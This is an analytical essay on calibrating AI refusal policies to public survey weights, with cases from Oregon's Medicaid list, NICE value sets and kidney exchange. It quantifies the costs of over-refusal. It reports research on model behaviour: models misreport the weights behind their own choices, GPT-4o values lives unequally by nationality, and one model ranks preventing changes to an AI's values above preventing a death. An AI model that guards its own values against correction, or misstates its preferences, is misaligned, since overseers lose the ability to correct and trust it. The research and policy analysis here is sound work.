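Even a perfect menu would suit only some decisions. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that alignment becomes a problem of collective choice once an AI system's decisions affect more than one person. A developer can therefore sort decisions by who bears the consequences.

| Decision | Who bears the consequences | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Length, tone and number of warnings | The user | Let each user choose |
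| Advice before writing a resignation letter | Mostly the user | Let each user choose |
| Information that users could use to harm themselves | The user, possibly in a crisis | One policy, with limited exceptions |
| Information that users could use to harm others | Other people | One policy |
| Which language to improve first | Speakers of every language | One policy |

Letting users choose a refusal policy could be worse than either policy alone. Suppose a million people ask a question, and 200 of them would use the answer to kill someone. A permissive assistant answers everyone, and 200 people die. A strict assistant refuses everyone, including 999,800 people it should have answered. If users can choose, the 200 will all pick the permissive version. If 100,000 people pick it in total and the rest pick the strict version, the result is 200 deaths and 900,000 wrongful refusals.

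A random mix of policies has a similar weakness. If the assistant followed a randomly chosen person's weight for each request, a user it refused could keep asking until it answered.

Self-harm is harder to classify, because the person who chooses the setting is also the person at risk. Someone might choose a permissive setting when well and still have it on during a crisis, or switch to it then. A developer could let users tighten their settings immediately but require a delay before loosening them.

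Personalisation can also cause harm that individual users don't notice. Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, so even decisions that seem private may need some common limits.

An assistant can use one set of weights and still treat people differently. Suppose the public considers one death as bad as 8,000 wrongful refusals, and answering a question about morphine leads to one death per 5,000 answers to the general public but one per 100,000 answers to verified hospice nurses. The assistant should then refuse the general public and answer the nurses. The nurses get a different reply because the risk is lower, even if their views about refusals are the same as everyone else's.

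## Turning the weights into an AI system's behaviour

A developer that has chosen a weight still has to get its assistant to act on it. The developer can write the weight into the model's guidelines, build it into the scores used to train the model, or use it to test the finished model. Each method requires information that the survey doesn't provide.

| Route | What the developer needs besides the weight | Where it breaks |
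|---|---|---|
| Written rule | An estimate of the risk in each kind of question | The model misjudges the risk or follows the rule only partly |
| Weighted sum of reward scores | A conversion from each score into the survey's units | The units of the scores change the weight without anyone noticing |
| Test of the model's choices | Questions with known risks, and the public's answers to them | Choices in the test differ from behaviour in use |

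### A written refusal rule

Suppose people in three surveys consider one harmful answer as bad as 10, 30 and 40 wrongful refusals, respectively. The refusal thresholds, given by 1/(1 + *w*), are then about a 9.1%, 3.2% and 2.4% chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Weight of 10 | Weight of 30 | Weight of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 2.8% | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| 5% | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
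| 15% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Disagreement about whether the weight should be 30 or 40 matters only for questions with a risk between 2.4% and 3.2%. If the assistant rarely gets such questions, a larger survey to settle the matter would waste money. Disagreement about whether the weight should be 10 or 30 affects a much wider band, from 3.2% to 9.1%.

Mistakes also do less harm near the threshold. If 1,000 people ask a question with a 2.8% risk, answering them all leads to 28 harmful answers, while refusing them all leads to 972 wrongful refusals. If the true weight is 30, the harmful answers are as bad as 840 wrongful refusals, so a developer that used 40 and refused everyone would do the equivalent of 132 wrongful refusals more harm than if it had answered. If the true weight is 10, the same mistake is as bad as 692 wrongful refusals.

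When risks are small, overestimating the risk threefold makes the assistant about as strict as tripling the weight would, so a developer that knows the weight to within 25% but the risk only to within a factor of ten should study the risk next. The relevant risk is the chance that an answer causes harm, which can be much lower than the chance that the person asking has bad intentions. If 10% of the people asking mean harm, but a refusal would stop only a fifth of them, the risk is 2%, and with a weight of 30 the assistant should answer.

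The rule changes if the assistant can also give partial answers. Suppose the public considers a partial answer 30% as bad as a refusal for someone with a good reason to ask, and that partial answers lead to harm a fifth as often as full ones. With a weight of 30, the assistant should answer in full up to a risk of about 1.2%, answer partially between 1.2% and 10.4%, and refuse above that. A survey that covered only full answers and refusals would miss this middle range.

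The developer could do the arithmetic in advance and write guidelines for each category of question, so that the model only has to recognise the category. This fails if a category mixes very different risks. For example, nine in ten questions in a category might have a risk of 0.1% and the rest a risk of 19.1%, which gives an average of 2%. With a weight of 30, a rule based on that average would have the assistant answer every question, although it should refuse the riskiest tenth.

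Alternatively, the developer could tell the model the weight and let it judge each case. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this kind of instruction on medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave patients' details to GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and asked for the probability of a given illness. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then used a logit model to estimate how many false alarms each AI model treated as equal to one missed illness.

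When a prompt stated the ratio to use, the models' choices usually moved towards it, but many stopped short or overshot. GPT-5's implied ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's did so most often. Telling a model the true probability of illness also changed the weights implied by its choices, so a developer can't assume that better risk estimates will leave the weights unchanged. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a developer should test whether its own model follows them.

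Asking the model which weight it uses is a poor check. The general cost ratios that models reported matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions. The ratios estimated from their choices matched 61% to 82%, partly because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions.

### Adding reward scores together

A developer can instead use the weight in training. One reward model scores helpfulness, another scores harm, and the developer subtracts a multiple of the second score from the first. The survey weight itself is the wrong multiple, because it compares numbers of people and the scores are in arbitrary units.

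Suppose the helpfulness model scores a full answer 2.5 points above a refusal when the user has a good reason to ask, and the harm model correctly estimates the chance of harm. A wrongful refusal then loses 2.5 points, so with a weight of 30 the developer must subtract 30 × 2.5 = 75 points for a harmful answer. If the developer subtracts only 30 points, the assistant scores best by answering whenever the risk of harm is below 7.7%, and it will behave as if the weight were 12.

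Rescaling both scores to the same spread doesn't fix this. If the chance of harm has a standard deviation of 0.02 in one set of training questions and 0.10 in another, dividing by the standard deviation makes each harmful answer count five times as much in the first set. The weight would then depend on which questions the developer collected.

Calibration has to start with outcomes, so the developer can group questions by harm score and compare each group's score with its observed or expert-estimated rate of harm. If questions with a score of 0.2 lead to harm only once in 200 answers, the developer should use 0.005 in the sum. The developer can then measure the average gap in helpfulness points between an answer and a refusal, and multiply it by the weight. The questions used for this should match the survey's description of a wrongful refusal, such as a day's wait for information. The developer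 needs to check the gap for each kind of question, because raters may score a chatty answer about vitamins higher than a plain one that spares a dying patient a night of pain.

A simple sum also ignores interactions. Detailed instructions help a nurse but make an answer worse if the reader is planning a poisoning. If the developer scores helpfulness and harm separately and adds them up, extra detail raises the total score no matter who receives it. One correction is to multiply the helpfulness score by the chance that the user has a legitimate purpose, and to score harm for each possible answer, since a vague answer may be less dangerous than a detailed one.

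Even correct scores can produce the wrong refusal threshold, because training also penalises the assistant for behaving differently from the original model. Suppose the original model answers 90% of these questions and the developer uses the correct 75 points. If the penalty strength λ is 1, a fully optimised assistant refuses more than half the time only when the risk is above 6.1%, which implies a weight of about 15. If λ is 0.25, the threshold is 3.9% and the implied weight is about 24. The developer therefore has to measure the trained assistant's threshold and adjust the scores until it matches the threshold from the survey.

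The weight may also fail outside the levels the survey covered. The draft refusal survey goes up to 200,000 wrongful refusals per million people. If training produces an assistant that wrongly refuses 900,000 per million, nobody knows whether the public would consider that 4.5 times as bad or much worse, since people might stop asking for medical information. A weight for one-day waits also doesn't apply to people who never find the information. A developer could set limits at the edges of the surveyed range and run a new survey before going beyond them.

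### Breaking ties between kidney patients

The fullest attempt to build public judgements into an algorithm concerns kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm searches for a combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several combinations tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public preferences to choose among them in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

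The researchers first asked 100 online participants which attributes a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age was the most common suggestion, with 80 in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. The researchers turned these into three attributes with two levels each, giving eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then chose which patient in each of the 28 possible pairs should get a single kidney.

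Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 choices. In their form of the model, a patient with score *a* is chosen over one with score *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The last column shows a second set of weights, which they used to test whether the size of the scores mattered.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Estimated score | Nearly equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
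| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
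| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The researchers also estimated the scores from the three attributes alone. The printed scores put several patients in a different order, but this may be a mistake in the table, because the numbers don't fit the model's formula. Swapping either one pair of scores or three pairs would make them fit, and with three pairs swapped, the two rankings would agree.

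A score of 1.000 against 0.236 means that about 81% of people would choose the first patient. Freedman and colleagues point out that it doesn't mean saving that patient is four times as important, so the scores are not tradeoff weights. If they were used as exchange rates, one patient in the top row would be worth about 360 in the bottom row. Nobody had compared different numbers of patients, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the combination of that size with the highest total score.

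In 20 simulations of five years each, both the original algorithm and the new one matched about 61.7% of patients overall. The original matched every type of patient at about the same rate, while the new one matched patients in the top row nearly twice as often as those in the bottom row. Almost all of the change affected hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Other patients usually got a match under either algorithm.

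Replacing the estimated scores with the nearly equal weights made very little difference. The developers would need only the public's ranking to break ties in this exchange, although the ranking could be unreliable for patients with similar scores, because people often change their answers to close calls. A refusal rule would need more than a ranking. A harmful answer ranks as worse than a wrongful refusal whether its weight is 30 or 3,000, but the threshold is 3.2% with the first weight and 0.03% with the second.

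Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores for real patients. The participants may not have represented the public, the survey covered only two ages, and the researchers would want patients, donors and doctors involved. The scores give no direct evidence about a 50-year-old, which is another case where the weights don't cover a level the survey left out.

### Comparing the model's choices with the public's

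The third route is to measure the weight implied by the assistant's behaviour and compare it with the survey weights. Researchers could collect realistic questions with known risks, from 0.1% to 20%, and find the risk level at which the assistant starts refusing more than half the time. If that level is 1%, the assistant's implied weight is 99. If the public's weights range from 20 to 40, the assistant is too strict.

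If a model's behaviour implies a weight outside the public's range, the cause could be the weight or the risk estimate. Yamin and colleagues' method of asking for a probability separately from a decision can help distinguish them. If the model estimates a 3% risk for questions where the true risk is 1%, its own estimate implies a weight of about 32, which is within the public's range. The developer should then improve the risk estimates and leave the weight unchanged.

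Researchers have already inferred exchange rates from language models' choices, mostly without a public survey to compare them with. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers asked each question 20 times, half with the options reversed, and fitted a random utility model similar to a logit. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with about 50% for a simulated model that answered at random.

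To get exchange rates, they asked about different quantities of each good and fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity, such as the number of lives saved in a country. Two quantities trade equally when their utilities match. By this measure, GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although models deny such preferences when asked directly.

The curve can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate between them is exp((gap in *b*) / *a*). A gap of 0.23 gives a rate of about 1.3 when *a* is 1, but about 10 when *a* is 0.1. A rate of 10 could therefore reflect a strong preference between nationalities, or a weak one in a model whose choices hardly respond to the number of lives.

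The prompt was also ambiguous, because it asked which "state of the world" the model would prefer without saying what would happen to the people in the other option. A model might treat the options as two pieces of news, whereas a human respondent would see a choice about whom to save. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts didn't set a common starting point, so each model could assume its own. Researchers comparing models with the public should ask both the same question and state the number of deaths under each option.

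Later work has found similar structure in models' choices but less stable numbers. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a rerun with a similar method by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that treated people of different races and sexes roughly equally. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

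The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's did change, and its largest value across the five contexts was typically 2.47 times its smallest. Some of that spread would appear even if context had no effect, because the estimates are noisy. Some rankings still changed considerably. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none when it had no context.

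If a refusal weight varied by the same factor, from 30 to 74, the threshold would fall from 3.2% to 1.3%. A developer should therefore test its assistant in the settings where people use it, such as a medical app or a long conversation, and compare each result with the survey.

A model's choices in a test may also fail to predict its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven newer models made coherent choices between outcomes. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, presented as a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

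| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly vary the quality of their work, but their own rankings did not reliably affect it. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Essay quality is also a very indirect measure of whether a model will refuse a task, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict patterns of refusal. The safest test for a refusal weight is therefore to count actual refusals.

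Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's choices to match a "citizen assembly". They trained Llama-3.1-8B on thousands of pairs of outcomes, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the citizens were simulated by another language model, which played six people per question using profiles drawn from US census data. A model can also agree with people about which of two outcomes is better but not about how much better it is, so one that scores highly against simulated citizens could still have a refusal weight far from the public's. To use this method for refusals, a developer would have to replace the simulated votes with real survey answers, include questions that state numbers of people, then check whether the trained assistant refuses at the intended risk.

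## Deciding whether public weights should bind

A developer that can make its assistant follow the public's weights still has to decide whether it should. Health authorities have faced the same decision with their own surveys. Officials rejected the survey results in two of the three cases below. In the third, they set the weights years before the main survey began.

### Oregon's ranked list of treatments

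Around 1990, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to more residents. A state commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments, and the state would fund the expansion by no longer paying for pairs below a cutoff. The ranking relied partly on a telephone survey about how health problems affect quality of life.

The plan needed federal approval, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused in August 1992. HHS (1992) concluded that the list conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act because it rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's. It argued that the survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions", because people without a disability systematically underrate life with one. The commission itself had reported that residents who had experienced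 a health problem considered it less severe than those who had not.

Oregon's lawyers did not dispute the bias but argued that it had only a limited effect. HHS replied that, by the state's own figures, replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one service by 161. This test measures the influence of the whole survey, including its accurate answers, so it can't show how much of the movement came from prejudice. A closer test would have ranked the services again using only the answers of people who had lived with each condition.

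HHS also told the commissioners to stop considering "quality of life" and "ability to function", which they had used to adjust the list by hand. A better survey could not have resolved this objection. Oregon could still consider costs and other factors that did not take disability into account. The interviews about paraplegia described earlier suggest that many people would sympathise with HHS.

The Clinton administration approved Oregon's plan in March 1993. According to *Breakthrough or Barrier?*, by the health policy organisation NASHP, the administration also asked for further changes after a Justice Department opinion on disability law. Oregon then used a ranked list for three decades. Until 2012, the state legislature decided how far down the list Medicaid would pay. That year, the federal Medicaid agency, CMS, stopped allowing changes that reduced benefits, according to an Oregon Health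 Authority fact sheet.

The federal permission also expires unless CMS renews it, which gives critics a regular opportunity to object. During the 2022 renewal, the National Council on Disability (2022), a federal agency, reminded CMS of the 1992 refusal. The terms CMS approved that year end the list's special permission by 1 January 2027. According to the Oregon Health Authority (2026), CMS confirmed in January 2026 that Oregon can no longer decide coverage by a treatment's position on the list.

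### England's value set

The main question in Oregon was whether the survey's values were fair to use, while in England it was whether researchers had measured the public's values properly. NICE, which decides whether the National Health Service should fund new treatments, relied on EQ-5D-3L weights from interviews in the early 1990s. In 2016, researchers released a value set for England for the newer EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, which can describe 3,125 health states.

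EEPRU, a university research unit, points out that British public bodies have to check the models behind their decisions. The health department commissioned it to check the model behind England's EQ-5D-5L value set, and the value set's developers shared their data and code. *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020) reports the results. Of the 996 respondents, 47% valued more than a fifth of the states inconsistently, for example by giving a higher value to a state that was worse in some respect and better in none. That was twice the rate for the older questionnaire. The time trade-off questions covered only 86 states, and the procedure for estimating the weights did not reach a stable result.

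People who said the time trade-offs were difficult were less likely to give problematic answers. Hernandez Alava and colleagues suggest that these people were trying harder, so screening out everyone who struggled could make the data worse.

Van Hout, Mulhern, Feng and colleagues (2020), who developed the value set, replied that many of the criticisms were misleading or irrelevant and defended their statistical model. NICE and the health department had already consulted four outside experts in 2019. NICE's *Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England* describes the process. The experts declared their interests, received the raw data and code, and did not discuss their conclusions with each other. Both sides could correct factual errors in the drafts. NICE promised to publish the reports, without committing to follow them.

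Manski (2019), in *NICE Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, recommended treating the survey as a pilot and collecting new data. The discrete choice questions had not stated how long each health state would last, so respondents' choices mixed their preferences with guesses about duration. The model also assumed that everyone gave the dimensions of health the same relative importance. Manski criticised both EEPRU and the value set's developers for offering no formal analysis of how best to select the health states for a survey. Fiebig, another expert, saw merit in some of the arguments defending the value set and noted that there was no gold standard to compare it with.

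NICE used its power to reject the new weights. In the 2019 update of *Use of the EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (2017), it cited concerns about the data and modelling and told companies to keep using the older value set, so weights from the 1990s stayed in use for several more years. The Office of Health Economics (OHE) complained that NICE had never asked whether the new set was better than the one it kept, so "the comparator became perfection". OHE had an interest, because it had received the funding to create the new set. But Manski made a similar point when asked whether NICE should use the new set, and declined to answer without knowing the alternatives.

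A replacement covering the whole UK appeared in March 2026. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that an independent team reviewed the study plan, checked the data at several points during collection and tested whether it could reproduce the results. NICE also commissioned researchers to estimate how the new weights would have changed past decisions. The table shows the change in the cost per QALY gained.

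| Medicines | Median change in cost per QALY | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| For cancer | −12% | 17 |
| For other conditions, extending life | −9% | 11 |
| For other conditions, not extending life | +59% | 11 |

A treatment in the last row that cost £25,000 per QALY under the old weights would cost about £39,700 under the new ones. That would move it from the bottom of the standard threshold range NICE (2025) announced, £25,000 to £35,000, to above the top. NICE warns that the 59% figure comes from a small sample and that modest price cuts could offset much of the change.

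NICE acknowledged that people with some disabling conditions, such as multiple sclerosis, could lose out because their treatments would look less cost-effective. It proposed to brief its committees about these groups rather than change the weights, whereas HHS had treated a disadvantage to disabled people as a reason to refuse. The cases differ in that cancer also counts as a disability in British law, so the new value set helps some disabled people and harms others. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the set. The association fears that some patients will lose access to medicines.

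### NICE's weights for severe illness

NICE also gives extra weight to QALYs from treatments for severe conditions. One test of severity is how many future QALYs a patient loses compared with someone without the condition.

| Future QALYs lost | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 12 | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 1.7 |

A treatment can also qualify if patients lose a large enough proportion of their future QALYs, which helps older people with few years left. With a weight of 1.7, a treatment that costs £40,000 per QALY counts as costing about £23,500.

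These weights replaced a rule that favoured treatments for people near the end of life. In *Questions from the public* (2025), NICE explains that it designed them for "opportunity cost neutrality" with the old rule. Extra spending on one group of patients leaves less for others, and neutrality means the new weights should leave no less money for other patients than the old rule did.

Neutrality limits the total extra weight but doesn't determine how to divide it fairly. If 10% of all QALYs go to patients in the most severe category and 20% to those in the middle one, weights of 1.7 and 1.2 add 11% to the total, but so do weights of 1.5 and 1.3. Public support for the rule that set the total extra weight is also uncertain, since Shah and colleagues' survey for NICE found no majority for treating the patient with less time left.

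Survey evidence could help with the division, but most of it is still to come. NICE and the health department have commissioned a larger stated-preference study, which NICE describes in *Questions from the public* (2026). The study's main phase began in January 2026, and the final report is due by the end of 2027. NICE has applied the severity weights since 2022 and says only that the study's results "could inform" them.

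NICE would have good reason not to promise more, because equity surveys disagree widely and a weight of 7 for severe illness would take far more from other patients than a weight of 1.7. NICE can reject the results on those grounds, but it answers to the health department for its decisions. The government can also change which treatments qualify without altering the weights. For example, it planned to take powers to direct NICE to raise the cost threshold.

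### A review procedure for refusal weights

None of these cases is a complete model for AI, but together they suggest a procedure.

| Step | Example from health | For a refusal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Open data | Researchers can request the data behind the UK value set | Publish anonymised answers, the full questionnaire and the code |
| Independent re-analysis | A separate team checked the UK data during collection | Have outsiders check the pilot and the final results |
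| Stated alternative | OHE and Manski both criticised its absence | Compare the survey weight with the one the assistant's current behaviour implies |
| Stated range | HHS cited the effect of replacing Oregon's survey values | List the questions that the assistant would answer at one end of the range and refuse at the other |
| Expiry date | Oregon's federal permission lapses unless CMS renews it | Set a date for a new survey |
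| A body that answers for the decision | NICE consults the public, and ministers answer to Parliament | Name who can reject the weight, and who can overrule them |

EEPRU re-analysed the data from England after the researchers had finished, when the only way to fix the problems it found was to run a new survey. A check after the first 100 interviews might have caught respondents' inconsistent answers while the researchers could still change the questions.

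Reviewers of a refusal weight should also have to say what the developer would use in its place. Suppose the survey gives a range of 2,000 to 8,000 wrongful refusals per death, and a reviewer finds that many respondents misunderstood the question. If the assistant currently behaves as if the weight were 50, the flawed survey may still be a better guide. Waiting for better data would do little harm if the assistant's implied weight is already 5,000, which is within the survey's range.

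A weight can't expire without a replacement, because the assistant has to start refusing at some level of risk. The developer therefore needs to begin the next survey early enough to finish before the current weight expires. NICE was still using its old value set in 2026, more than 30 years after the interviews it was based on. A refusal weight could go out of date much sooner. If refused users can get the same information elsewhere in ten minutes, a weight based on a one-day wait no longer reflects how a refusal affects them.

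The last step is the hardest for AI developers to copy. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked the government whether the new value set would reduce access to medicines that improve quality of life without extending life, and a health minister had to respond (Ahmed, 2026, *Medical Treatments*). A developer can publish its reasons for choosing a weight, but no elected official has to defend the choice.

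### Prejudice and minority rights

A survey could pass every technical check and still have no claim to authority. Oregon's residents may have reported their views accurately, but some of those views were uninformed or prejudiced.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix people's values with social pressure, addiction and passing fashions. Economists have proposed ways to "launder" preferences by removing such influences, but the paper points out that preferences alone can't settle which influences count as distortions. If a respondent would accept more wrongful refusals for people with a mental illness than for anyone else, researchers can't tell from the survey whether to count that answer as a value or a prejudice.

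Even unprejudiced weights can lead to a policy that wrongs a minority. Suppose that 20,000 of the million people who ask the assistant dangerous-sounding questions mention a psychiatric diagnosis, and that answering all 20,000 would lead to six deaths. If one death counts as much as 4,000 wrongful refusals, six deaths count as much as 24,000, so refusing the entire group does less weighted harm than answering it. Nearly all of them would lose access to health information because of what a few others with a diagnosis might do.

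A developer can prevent this by ruling out some policies before it applies any weights. Such a constraint can still take risk into account. Oregon's list would have covered liver transplants for most people with cirrhosis but not for those whose cirrhosis was caused by alcohol. HHS objected that this decision was based entirely on a disabling condition, alcoholism. It suggested that Oregon could instead follow Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, which required evidence that these patients had enough social support to help with rehabilitation. The assistant could similarly respond to signs of immediate danger in a conversation and ignore the diagnosis.

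Constraints protect people only if somebody enforces them. Oregon could not decide for itself whether its list was lawful, but a developer that writes its own constraints can also delete them. Texas already prohibits developing AI systems for discriminatory purposes, as Nelson notes in *What Do We Want From AI?*. But that ban might not cover a developer that adopted the public's weights in good faith and disadvantaged a minority by accident, which is closer to what happened in Oregon.

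### Values that resist a number

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises the more basic objection that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of outcomes leaves out most of what those values mean. Two people may both accept 4,000 wrongful refusals to prevent a death, one because they want to minimise suffering and the other because they think an assistant must never be an accomplice. They might disagree completely about a case in which the assistant's answer played only a small part in the death.

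Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. A survey can test for this. Suppose a respondent says that preventing ten deaths and sparing 40,000 people a day's wait are equally good. If the two really are equal to them, they should prefer the first option once it prevents 11 deaths. If they still can't choose, they may not have an exact exchange rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention models that represent a value as an interval instead of a single number. Researchers could record that this person weighs one death as equal to between 2,000 and 10,000 day-long waits, and the developer would need another way to decide cases within that range.

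Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good health assistant, for example, would not help a poisoner or treat every nurse as a suspect. Such a standard explains more about why a refusal is right or wrong than a weight does. But the assistant can't tell the nurse from the poisoner with certainty, so the developer still has to choose how much risk to accept.

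Their objection also leaves room for some surveys, because they accept that AI systems can learn from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. Deciding whether to refuse one type of health question could be such a task if most respondents were willing to trade waits against deaths. But if a third insisted that no number of waits could justify a death, a weight calculated from the other answers would misrepresent the public.

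Replacing numbers with written principles would not remove the difficulty. Edelman and colleagues also criticise AI constitutions and published specifications, because a text can be vague or reduce to slogans. They want richer models that record the reasons for each value and how values support one another, but acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

### From survey results to authority

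Supporters of public weights can reply that every refusal policy implies a weight anyway, usually one that nobody outside the company sees. Without a survey, the company's staff make the tradeoff themselves, as OpenAI's staff did when they chose which proposals from its public consultation to adopt.

This is a strong argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that the public's weight should replace the developer's. An implied weight describes the result of a policy, and the people who wrote the policy may have had good reasons they never expressed as a number. A developer could publish its implied weight next to the public's and explain the difference. That requires no new institution, although outsiders would need enough access to the model to check the developer's figure.

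Another reply gives surveys a smaller role. Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, draw on constitutional economics, which studies the rules people could agree to live under. They treat measures of social value as tools for resolving conflicts, not as quantities to maximise. In their proposal, representatives of the people affected would compare the options on several criteria and agree on a set of values. Researchers would then use preference surveys to check those values.

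For refusals, a panel might include nurses, patients, bereaved relatives and people whom assistants have wrongly refused to help. Suppose the panel agrees on a weight of 3,000 after hearing evidence and arguments. If a public survey gives a range of 2,000 to 8,000, the survey supports the panel's weight. If the panel had agreed on 50, the survey would be a reason to reopen the discussion, but not to overrule the panel automatically. The panel might have learned something that the public didn't know, or its loudest members might have dominated.

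This arrangement addresses several of the objections because panel members can give reasons, challenge prejudiced ones and refuse to put some outcomes on a common scale. Nelson likewise gives opinion polls a "crucial but limited role", partly because people's views of a new technology can change quickly as they learn about it. Nelson thinks that deliberation produces more stable positions and that people settle their shared values through democratic politics.

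However, a panel of representatives depends on an institution that AI development lacks. Somebody has to choose the representatives, and the panel's decisions need some force. If the developer picks the panel and can ignore it, the panel is only advisory. NICE's committees have a recognised role in a public health service, and NICE is accountable to a government that voters can remove. An AI company sells the same assistant in many countries, and users in one country can't vote out another country's government. Nelson suggests that states could require AI firms to give employees and the local community substantial representation on their boards. This would give some of the people affected a formal say, but not users elsewhere.

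| Reply to the objections | What a developer can do alone | What needs an outside institution |
|---|---|---|
| Developers already use weights, unseen | Publish the weight that its assistant's behaviour implies | A right for outsiders to check it |
| Constraints can protect minorities | Rule out discriminatory policies in advance | A regulator or court that can enforce the rules against the developer |
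| Surveys can inform representatives | Fund a survey and convene an advisory panel | Representatives whom the developer did not choose and cannot ignore |

Until such institutions exist, a developer could, before the survey, promise to use a weight within the reviewed range or publish its reasons for not doing so. That would make it harder to discard an inconvenient result. But the developer could still break its promise, whereas Oregon had to change its list before the federal government would let the state use it.
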